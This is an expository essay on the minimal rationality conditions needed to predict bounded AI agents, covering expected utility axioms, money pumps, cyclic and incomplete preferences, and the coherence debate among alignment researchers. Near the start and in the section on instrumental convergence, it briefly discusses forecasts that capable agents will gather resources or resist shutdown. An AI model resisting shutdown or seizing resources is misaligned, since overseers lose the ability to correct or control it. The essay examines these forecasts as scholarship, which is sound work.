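# The weakest rationality conditions that still make bounded AI agents predictable

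## Choice, utility and what counts as a prediction

An AI agent is software that acts over many steps to pursue a goal, for example by browsing the web, running code or carrying out a whole project. Many forecasts about very capable agents, such as that they will gather resources or resist shutdown, assume that the agents maximise expected utility. An agent that does this assigns a number (a utility) to every outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on human values, have traditionally expected advanced systems to behave this way.

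This assumption is strong. Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computing power, and its choices may be less consistent than the theory requires. The least rationality we must assume to forecast an agent's choices depends on the forecast, and explaining how requires some terms from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

### Preferences, lotteries and decision trees

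An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if it ranks A at least as high as B. It strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent between them if both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two readings of preference. Many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. On the economists' reading, when a machine has to pick one of two options, its pick already counts as a preference, even if it has no view about which is better.

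A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1.

Decision theorists represent a sequence of choices as a tree whose branches are the options at each point. Their stock example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He can have the crew tie him to the mast and reach home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained and choose, once he hears the song, whether to sail on or stay on the island for good. He would most like to get home unrestrained and would least like to stay, but he knows that the song will change his mind. A naive agent takes the branch that looks best at the start and ends up on the island. A sophisticated agent plans around what it expects its later self to choose, and asks to be tied up. Some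 theorists also defend resolute choice, in which the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start even if its preferences change. The Stanford entry questions whether an agent could really choose against its own preferences. Naive and sophisticated Ulysses want the same things when they set out but act differently, so predicting a sequence of choices requires a premise about how the agent plans as well as what it wants.

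### The four axioms and the utility scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account of rational preference over lotteries in 1944. It rests on four axioms.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. | The agent can rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. | An agent that ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. |
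| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. | People cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a minute chance of death for a small gain. |
| Independence | If A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise ranks at least as high as one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise. | An agent that ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok ranks a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home at least as high as a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home. |

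All four axioms have critics. Completeness rules out preference gaps, which are pairs of options that the agent neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in such gaps. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences makes a series of trades that leave it worse off by its own standards.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

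EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … ,

where lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. The result concerns description only. An agent can satisfy the axioms without computing an expected utility or storing u anywhere in its code.

The Stanford entry's holiday example shows how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then offer the agent a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75. If we had set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is the same scale with a different zero and unit.

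That one measurement determines every further choice among lotteries over the three cities. If the agent is offered Bangkok or a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), it should take Bangkok, because Bangkok's utility of 0.75 exceeds the lottery's expected utility of 0.6. If it is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff or an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff, it should take the coin flip, because 0.875 exceeds 0.85.

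Much of this power disappears without the last two axioms. With only completeness and transitivity, we can still number a finite set of options so that preferred options get higher numbers, but only the order of the numbers means anything. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If we renumber the top outcome from 5 to 10, the order stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5. A forecaster who knows only the order therefore has no grounds for predicting which gamble the agent will take.

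The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, but real agents act on their own beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a probability function from axioms on preferences. His axioms are more demanding than the theorem's, and some of them concern the richness of the options more than the agent's rationality.

### Three kinds of prediction

The holiday forecasts predict new choices from past ones. In practice, such a forecast can fail for lack of evidence even if the agent is perfectly rational. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an agent whose beliefs fit the data from a known environment will do after someone intervenes to hold part of that environment at a set value. The data cover only some of the cases that the intervention creates, so the forecaster can work out only a range for the expected utility that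 the agent assigns to each option. The agent is "weakly predictable" if the forecaster can rule out at least one option. An option is ruled out when the bottom of another option's range is above the top of its own by more than a margin λ. The margin allows for a bounded agent that can tell two options apart only when their utilities differ enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that utility runs from 0 to 1, and that in the data the relevant variable already had its new value 80 per cent of the time, and had it together with the context of interest 60 per cent of the time. If option d averaged 0.9 in those latter cases and option d* averaged 0.2, the worst case for d is 0.54/0.8, or about 0.68, and the best case for d* is 0.32/0.8, or 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the forecaster can rule out d*. If the two shares are instead 50 and 37.5 per cent, with the same averages, the worst case for d drops to about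 0.39 and the best case for d* rises to about 0.66. The forecaster can then no longer rule out d*, even though the agent is no less rational. A prior question is whether a finite record of choices fits utility maximisation at all. Economists have exact tests for that, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies to AI models.

Other forecasts start from the agent's goals. Someone who knows that a chess engine is trying to win can predict, without having seen it play, that it will take a free queen. But the forecaster also needs to know what information the agent is acting on. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a drone that tries to deliver a pizza but sets it down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's location.

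The most ambitious forecasts are made without knowing an agent's goals. Examples are the claims that capable agents will gather resources or resist shutdown. These claims rest on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means. Such a forecast has to hold across a range of possible goals, so whether it is correct depends on which goals the range includes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory implies little about behaviour unless the space of utility functions is limited.

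### The triviality problem

Their argument draws on a difficulty that affects all three kinds of forecast, which is that the axioms constrain preferences over outcomes without specifying what counts as an outcome. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are cities and the agent could have stayed put, it has paid $150 to end up where it started, which violates transitivity. If outcomes are entire histories of the world, the same choices don't violate transitivity, since the agent may simply prefer histories that include the round trip.

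The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any policy, meaning any rule that fixes an agent's action after each possible history, maximises some utility function. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that ever departs from it scores less, so the agent maximises U. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. Shah concluded that theorems of this type cannot show that an intelligent system will pursue goals in any ordinary sense without a further premise, such as one about what people will choose to build.

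Suppose a robot has moved left, right, left, right for ten steps. Shah's construction gives that record a utility of 10 and any other record at most 9. But a utility function that rewards moving left next fits the ten steps as well as one that rewards moving right, so a forecaster can't use expected utility theory alone to rule out any move at step eleven.

Ngo objects to avoiding this problem by defining outcomes as snapshots of the world at a moment. He argues that no theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots, and that the restriction excludes sensible goals. For example, a writer may want at least one person to read a book in every one of the next thousand years, and no single snapshot can show that this goal has been met. Snapshots can also be too detailed. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so strictly speaking it never returns to the same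 state or completes a circle. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's exact definitions but stood by its broad argument.

Decision theorists knew about the problem before it arose in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Some theorists restrict how outcomes can be described, either by choosing the description that best balances fit and simplicity or by ruling that an agent cannot reasonably care about certain differences. Others accept that nothing can violate the theory and use it to organise what we know of an agent's beliefs and desires. The second response may help with interpreting an agent, but it doesn't help with forecasting what the agent will do, because the theory then rules out no behaviour.

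The main reply to Shah in the AI debate has been to specify what counts as a resource. Living things and machines run on limited energy, time or money. If an agent values money only for what it buys, wasting money is a loss by the agent's own standards, so the axioms again rule out some behaviour. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes an agent that pays small fees to trade fruit in a circle. Money also buys fruit, and the agent prefers any fruit to none, so the fees leave it worse off. The reply is sound, and Shah accepts it for particular systems whose scarce resources one can name. But it depends on the premise about fruit and money, which is a claim about what this agent wants. The axioms yield predictions only if we fix the outcomes in advance, on grounds other than the behaviour we want to explain.

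### What "weakest" means

Condition X is weaker than condition Y if every agent that satisfies Y also satisfies X, but some agent satisfies X and not Y. For example, many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that any gaps could be filled without breaking the other axioms. This is weaker than requiring transitive preferences with no gaps. The ordering is partial because some sets of conditions can't be ranked. If we drop only completeness from the standard axioms, or only independence, neither of the two resulting sets is weaker than the other.

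A set of independently meaningful conditions is minimal if it yields the prediction, given the evidence, and stops yielding it when we drop any condition. A minimal set is more useful than the literally weakest condition that supports the prediction, which is the prediction itself.

Several different sets of axioms may each be enough to support a prediction. Suppose we know that an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We also know that it prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and Dublin to a coin flip between Amsterdam and Dublin. There are two ways to predict that it will prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. Transitivity alone gives this prediction from the first two preferences. Completeness and independence together give it from the preference between coin flips. If the agent ranked Amsterdam at least as high as Cardiff, independence would require it to rank the coin flips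 the same way, which it doesn't. Completeness then implies that it prefers Cardiff. Neither route presupposes the other, because an agent with circular preferences can satisfy completeness and independence, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can satisfy transitivity.

The minimal set of conditions also depends on the prediction. The earlier agent was indifferent between Bangkok and a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff. To predict that it will choose Bangkok over a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, we need only transitivity and the principle that a lottery improves when probability moves from a worse prize to a better one. To predict that it will choose a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff over an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff, we also need independence, which lets us replace Bangkok in the coin flip with its equivalent lottery. An agent that gives extra weight to a gamble's worst result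 may satisfy the other three axioms and the principle about lotteries, and still choose the 85 per cent chance.

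## Cyclic preferences and the argument that exploitable agents disappear

The best-known argument for expected utility theory starts with an agent whose preferences form a cycle. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She would give up $500 to move one step up in rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she values an extra $1,000 more than two steps in rank, so she prefers C to A.

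She holds A when the dean offers her C for a $20 bribe, and she pays. He then offers to replace C with B for another $20, and she pays again. Finally, he offers to replace B with A for $20, and she pays a third time. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

This is a money pump. It works only if she values money and would pay the dean something, even just a cent, to act on each of her preferences. Whether it works also depends on how she plans.

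### How the agent plans

Suppose the professor knows from the start that the dean will make exactly these three offers, and reasons backwards. At the third offer, she would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 less, while refusing it would let her keep C. She would refuse, because she prefers C. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for $20, which she prefers to keeping A. The money pump fails because she pays only once and ends up with something she prefers.

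Gustafsson answers by changing the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep A and make no more offers. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B free, again with no more offers if she accepts. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C free. She would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A with $20 less, and she prefers A even at that price. So she pays $20 for a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

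The professor was sophisticated in both schemes. Like Ulysses, she could instead have been naive and followed whichever plan looked best at the start, or resolute and stuck to her first plan. She could also have been myopic and treated each choice as if it were her last. How much she loses depends on which of these approaches she takes.

Circular preferences make it hard to say which plan looks good, because for every contract there is another that the professor prefers. The table is based on the assumptions that a naive professor will consider any plan unless another gives her the same contract for less, and that the resolute professor plans to refuse everything.

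| Planning | Three swaps at $20 each | $20 to stop, then free swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Ends with A, $60 poorer | Ends with C, pays nothing |
| Naive | May end with A, $60 poorer | Ends with B or C, pays nothing |
| Sophisticated | Ends with C, $20 poorer | Ends with A, $20 poorer |
| Resolute | Keeps A, pays nothing | Keeps A, pays nothing |

A forecaster who knows only that an agent has circular preferences can't predict that it will lose money. The dean has to know how the agent plans before he can choose the right scheme, and only the resolute planning rule is safe from both schemes.

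The resolute professor avoids exploitation because she sticks to her plan and keeps A at the last free swap, even though she prefers C to A at that point. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice, and he argues that refusing C means acting against her own preference at the moment of choice. If adopting the plan changed her preferences so that she now ranks A first, they are no longer cyclic, which concedes his point. She might also say that she cares about keeping to plans for its own sake, but he denies that a past decision is by itself a reason for anything.

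These are objections to calling resolute choice rational, and they don't bear on whether an AI system will choose that way. A program that stores a plan and executes it will keep contract A even if resolute choice is irrational.

### Acyclicity and choice from menus

The professor violates acyclicity, the condition that an agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. It holds exactly when every finite menu contains an unbeaten option, meaning one to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else on the menu.

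If the agent's preferences contain a cycle, the menu made up of the options in that cycle has no unbeaten option. Conversely, suppose some finite menu has no unbeaten option. Then from any option on it, we can move to one the agent prefers, then to one it prefers to that, and so on. Because the menu is finite, this path must eventually return to an option it has already visited, which completes a cycle.

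An agent can satisfy acyclicity and still violate transitivity. For example, a coffee drinker might not taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so be indifferent within each pair, but be able to tell three from one and prefer three. Her preferences violate transitivity, but when offered all three cups she can still choose two lumps or three, since she prefers no other cup to either. The dean's second scheme doesn't work on her as it stands, because it needs a strict preference at every step. Gustafsson extends the scheme by assuming that adding a small charge to one of two equally good options always makes the agent choose the other.

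An intermediate condition, Suzumura consistency, forbids any loop of weak preferences that includes a strict one. The coffee drinker violates this condition, but an agent that prefers A to B and B to C and has a preference gap between A and C satisfies it. Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires Suzumura consistency but not completeness or transitivity.

Acyclicity guarantees that there is something to choose. A forecaster can use contraction consistency to predict choices from one menu to another. This condition requires that an agent who chooses an option from a large menu also be willing to choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives the example of a diner who violates the condition by picking apple pie over brownies but switching to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.

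Contraction consistency lets one observation support many predictions. If a diner picks brownies from five desserts, brownies must be acceptable on each of the 14 smaller menus that include them and at least one other dessert. The condition also supports some predictions about larger menus. If the diner accepts only pie when choosing between pie and any one of the other four desserts, then pie is the only dessert the diner can choose from all five, because any other choice would also have to be acceptable against pie.

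The professor can't satisfy this condition if her choices between pairs follow her preferences. When she is offered all three contracts, she has to take one. If she takes A, the condition requires her to be willing to take A when only A and C are on offer, but she takes C from that pair. The same problem arises if she takes B or C.

Contraction consistency alone doesn't guarantee that an agent's choices follow from a preference relation. That also requires expansion consistency, which means that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that an agent satisfies both conditions exactly when, for some preference relation, it always chooses the options to which no other on the menu is preferred.

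Sen also described sensible people who violate contraction consistency. A modest guest won't take the largest slice of cake, so removing that slice can change which of the others the guest takes. Brandt and Harrenstein suggest redescribing each option as a slice together with the slices left for others. This removes the violation, but it also makes the options on the two menus different, so the guest's first choice no longer predicts the second.

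### From money pumps to expected utility

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied money pumps to AI in his talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). He claimed that an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources and gain nothing in return by its own values. In his paper of the same name (Omohundro, 2008), he predicted that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions.

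Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice trades fruit at inconsistent prices. She starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky holds that many theorems connect losses of this kind with departures from expected utility.

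Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* sets out his forecast most fully. It has three premises:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, some series of choices will leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong optimisation, whether by programmers, by training or by the agent itself, removes losses that are cheap to avoid.
3. An agent that shows no such losses will look to us like an expected utility maximiser.

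The third premise includes the words "to us" because Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, an agent asked how likely theorem A is may give a lower answer than when asked how likely it is that A and lemma B are both true, because mentioning B helps it see how to prove A. This is incoherent, since A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large violation in advance. He argues that if a violation is simple enough for us to foresee, a more capable agent can remove it without too much computation.

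### Does every violation lead to a loss?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies the first premise. He argues that no theorem connects every departure from expected utility with a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem contain nothing about trades or losses. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, does concern policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

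The mistake was common, and *AI prediction case study 5* makes it too, even though it criticises Omohundro's argument. It attributes the result about exploitation to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and objects only to the further step that an AI will therefore be driven to maximise expected utility.

Without a theorem, the first premise depends on money-pump arguments, which need assumptions about planning. Gustafsson's book-length defence of these arguments is the strongest case against Thornley. He offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, each against an agent that knows all the offers in advance. His arguments for transitivity and the full independence axiom presuppose completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness and argues that an agent with preference gaps can avoid the money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already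 turned down.

That escape doesn't help the professor, because Thornley's proof that it works assumes transitive strict preferences. Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences also doesn't assume completeness. The argument against cycles therefore doesn't depend on whether preferences must be complete, although it still requires an agent that plans ahead and ignores its past. It supports only acyclicity, which is a much weaker condition than expected utility maximization.

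Continuity is hard to defend with a money pump, even for Gustafsson. Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar. It will then pay the same price, say a cent, to remove any risk of death, however small. Gustafsson regards this as almost a money pump, since the seller gives up almost nothing. But the agent gets a lower risk of death for its cent, so the loss isn't certain.

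The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that capable AI would avoid such payments. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and pay a fixed sum to make it even slightly less likely.

### Irrational preferences and trained systems

If all of Gustafsson's arguments succeed, they show that certain preferences are irrational, but not that optimisation will remove them, as the second premise claims. Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if they would force a loss in some possible situation, however unlikely. He says he isn't arguing that such situations are common or that circular preferences have bad effects. A forecaster needs to know how often the situations arise, because training can only respond to losses that happen or that someone foresees.

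Bales argues that opportunities to exploit an agent with cyclic preferences may be rare. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. If the cycle includes a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to that mineral can run the money pump. Exploiters also have other methods, such as fraud or better knowledge of the stock market, which work just as well on an agent that satisfies all the axioms.

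Bales also points to organisations that survive competition despite circular preferences. Suppose that on a company board Alice ranks Z first, then X, then Y. Bob's order is X, Y, Z and Carol's is Y, Z, X. By majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies under heavy competitive pressure still decide by majority vote. Bales admits that the comparison with a trained AI system is loose, but the example shows that an exploitable procedure can last if few people exploit it or if it has other advantages.

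Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could go into making the system better at its tasks. A system with circular preferences might even have reason not to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would sometimes pay to replace C with A, even though the original system prefers C.

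The largest burden may be computation. Bales reports the argument that maximising expected utility is intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail. Behaving as if it maximised expected utility is no easier, since any mechanism that always made the right choices would have solved the same problem. Just 50 independent yes-or-no facts about the world give about 10¹⁵ possible states, while checking a fixed list of 1,000 options for cycles involves fewer than 500,000 pairs. Based on computation alone, we should expect optimisation to remove cycles among familiar options well before it produces anything close to full expected utility maximisation.

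Bales accepts weaker versions of the forecast. An advanced system might approximately maximise expected utility, or do so only in common situations or when dealing with people who could exploit it. He adds that even then, a forecaster would learn little without knowing something about the system's utility function.

### A pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that losses create pressure towards coherence but do not guarantee that any system will reach it. Losses give an agent a reason to revise its preferences, its makers a reason to change it, and more coherent competitors an advantage.

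Grace also answers Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. She argues that what matters is whether the behaviour fits the agent's actual preferences. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes, when the basic one cost $5. Some utility function rewards this sequence. But if the assistant really wants a good membership and more money for its user, it has wasted a dollar a week, and it or its makers have a reason to fix that.

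Grace expects such repairs to leave most of an agent's preferences in place. An agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of purchases for its own sake. The repaired agent also wastes less, so it should pursue its goals more effectively. Grace offers this as a guess, and it is plausible.

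The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts lists the conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to matter. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change. The professor might not, because her $60 loss came from three trades she regarded as improvements.

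Training can make an agent more coherent without the agent noticing anything. However, *Agency and Coherence* argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance, pushes less towards coherence than an environment full of agents looking for weaknesses to exploit. This weaker pressure still accumulates with enough training.

The training pressure against a cycle should depend on how often the cycle costs the system something. Suppose a training process scores an agent by the money it has left after each task. A cycle that costs $60 once in every hundred tasks lowers the average score by 60 cents, which training could easily detect. If the same cycle comes up once in ten million tasks, it lowers the average by six millionths of a dollar, and random variation between tasks would probably hide it. We can therefore predict with some confidence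 that frequent and expensive cycles will disappear from heavily trained agents. We would have to measure agents, including language models, to find out whether rare or harmless cycles remain.

Yudkowsky allows for similar exceptions. A particular kind of incoherence might survive optimisation because the process misses it or because it does no damage. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware, and then prevent it from modifying itself. He takes these possibilities seriously enough to advise developers not to rely on an advanced agent's coherence for safety without other safeguards.

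## Incomplete preferences and what they leave predictable

The case against cyclic preferences leaves open whether an agent may have preference gaps. An agent has a gap between A and B if neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. An observer can't tell from a single choice whether the agent has a gap or is indifferent, because the agent may take either option in both cases.

The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from a gap in an agent's preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. Now suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but has no preference between either of these and a long-lost wedding album (B). Then its lack of preference between the egg and the album is a gap. A single utility function can't represent this gap as a tie, because A+ and A would both have the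 same utility as B, and therefore as each other, even though the agent prefers A+ to A.

To distinguish gaps in preference from indifference, Gustafsson (2022) asks in *Money-Pump Arguments* whether making either option even slightly worse would settle the choice. If it would, he treats the agent as indifferent.

Applying the test to a machine requires offering it each pair many times. An agent that picks at random between incomparable options will always take A+ over A, but it will sometimes take A over B and sometimes B over A+. A single round of choices can therefore look like a cycle even though the agent's preferences contain none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds a similar fault in the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data generally have to pick one of two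 options and can't say that the two are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

### From one utility function to a set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted in 1944 that a person can always say which of two options they prefer. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" as an alternative but didn't develop it. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He looked for a single utility function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected value whenever the agent has a strict preference, and gives both lotteries the same expected value whenever it is indifferent. Such a function helps to find an acceptable option, but it also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't, so it doesn't show where the gaps in the agent's preferences are. In 1986 Truman Bewley traced such gaps to unsettled beliefs.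 His agent has one utility function and several probability functions, and it prefers one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under every probability function.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They kept transitivity and independence, strengthened continuity slightly and dropped completeness. An agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

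p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. The agent has a gap between p and q when some function in U favours p and another favours q. If one function is enough to represent the preferences, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

A 2002 draft of the paper gives the stronger continuity condition. If two sequences of lotteries each approach a limit, and the agent weakly prefers every lottery in the first sequence to its partner in the second, it must also weakly prefer the first limit to the second. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a weaker continuity condition is enough in spaces of countable dimension, but not in larger ones.

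The set U is unique in a looser sense than a single utility function. We can add any weighted average of functions in U without changing the preferences, because an option that does at least as well on each function also does at least as well on their average. Two functions can therefore represent a range of views about how to trade one good against another.

In Thornley's example of a career choice, an agent cares about love and money. Its weight on each can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two weights add up to 1. We need only the functions at the two ends of the range.

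| Career | Love | Money | u₁ (0.4 love, 0.6 money) | u₂ (0.6 love, 0.4 money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+, accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B, musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they disagree about A and B both before and after the raise, so the agent has a gap that passes the small-improvement test. A raise that took the money score to 16 would close the gap, because the two functions would then give the accountant scores of 9.6 and 6.4.

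The set also determines many choices between lotteries. Suppose the agent can keep A or take a gamble that yields A+ with probability q and B otherwise. On u₂ the gamble is always better. On u₁ the gamble is worth 4 + 2.6q, which exceeds A's value of 6 when q is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Above that threshold we can predict the agent will gamble, even though it may end up with B, a career it doesn't rank against A.

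Some of these forecasts depend on independence. Let C be a career that scores 4.5 for both love and money, and so 4.5 on both functions. The agent doesn't rank C against A or B. But a coin flip between A and B is worth 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the coin flip to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes Negative Dominance, an axiom that rules this out. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that the axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. The axiom has some intuitive force, and a forecaster who isn't sure an agent satisfies independence shouldn't count on it to choose the coin flip.

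Other forecasts need weaker assumptions. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two envelopes gets contract A and which gets contract B, and someone then adds a dollar to the left one. The agent can't see inside. Every function in U ranks the left envelope higher, but whichever way the coin landed, the agent has a gap between what the two envelopes contain. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. Statewise Maximality allows the agent to take the right envelope, because the agent doesn't prefer the left one's contents in either case. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues against that principle and for stochastic dominance, which favours a lottery if we can reach it from the other by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones. We can turn the right envelope's lottery into the left one's by adding a dollar to each possible outcome.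 Stochastic dominance alone therefore supports the forecast that the agent will take the left envelope.

### The money pump for gaps

The standard money pump against gaps has two steps. The agent knows both offers in advance and starts with A+.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A+. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so its preferences allow the swap.
2. The trader then offers A in exchange for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A, so its preferences allow this swap too.

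If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up as an accountant without the raise, when it could have kept the raise by doing nothing. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump, because the last option is a slightly worse version of the first. In a single-sweetening money pump, the last option is a slightly better version of the first. The agent starts with A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A+. An agent that refuses the first swap is left with A when it could have had A+.

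Neither scheme forces a loss. The career-chooser can refuse either swap without going against any preference, whereas the professor with cyclic preferences preferred the next contract at each swap. Gustafsson accepts that the agent's freedom to refuse makes the single-souring scheme a poor way to exploit anyone. If the agent stops at B, the trader has only exchanged one contract for another.

Gustafsson therefore designed a scheme that does force a loss, given two assumptions about planning. The first is that only the options still open should affect a choice. The second is a rule of caution, under which an agent avoids a path that might leave it with something worse than a sure alternative and can't leave it with anything better. Suppose the agent holds A, and a few dollars more or less don't close the gap between A and B. It faces up to four offers:

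1. Pay $1 to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, pay $2 to keep A and receive no more offers.
3. If it refuses again, swap A for B free and receive no more offers.
4. If it refuses a third time, swap A for B at a cost of $1, or keep A free.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might keep A or pay $1 for B, since it has a gap between them. If it refused the third offer, it could therefore end up with B and $1 less, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to B, so it would accept B. The second offer is then a choice between B and A with $2 less. The agent has a gap between these too, so it might pay the $2. If it refused the first offer, it could therefore end up with A and $2 less, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to A with $1 less. So it pays $1 at the first offer, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all four offers.

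### Letting the past break ties

Thornley replies with a planning rule he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent compares the final results of all the trade sequences open to it. It rules out any sequence if another would do at least as well on every function in U and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences and carries out its choice.

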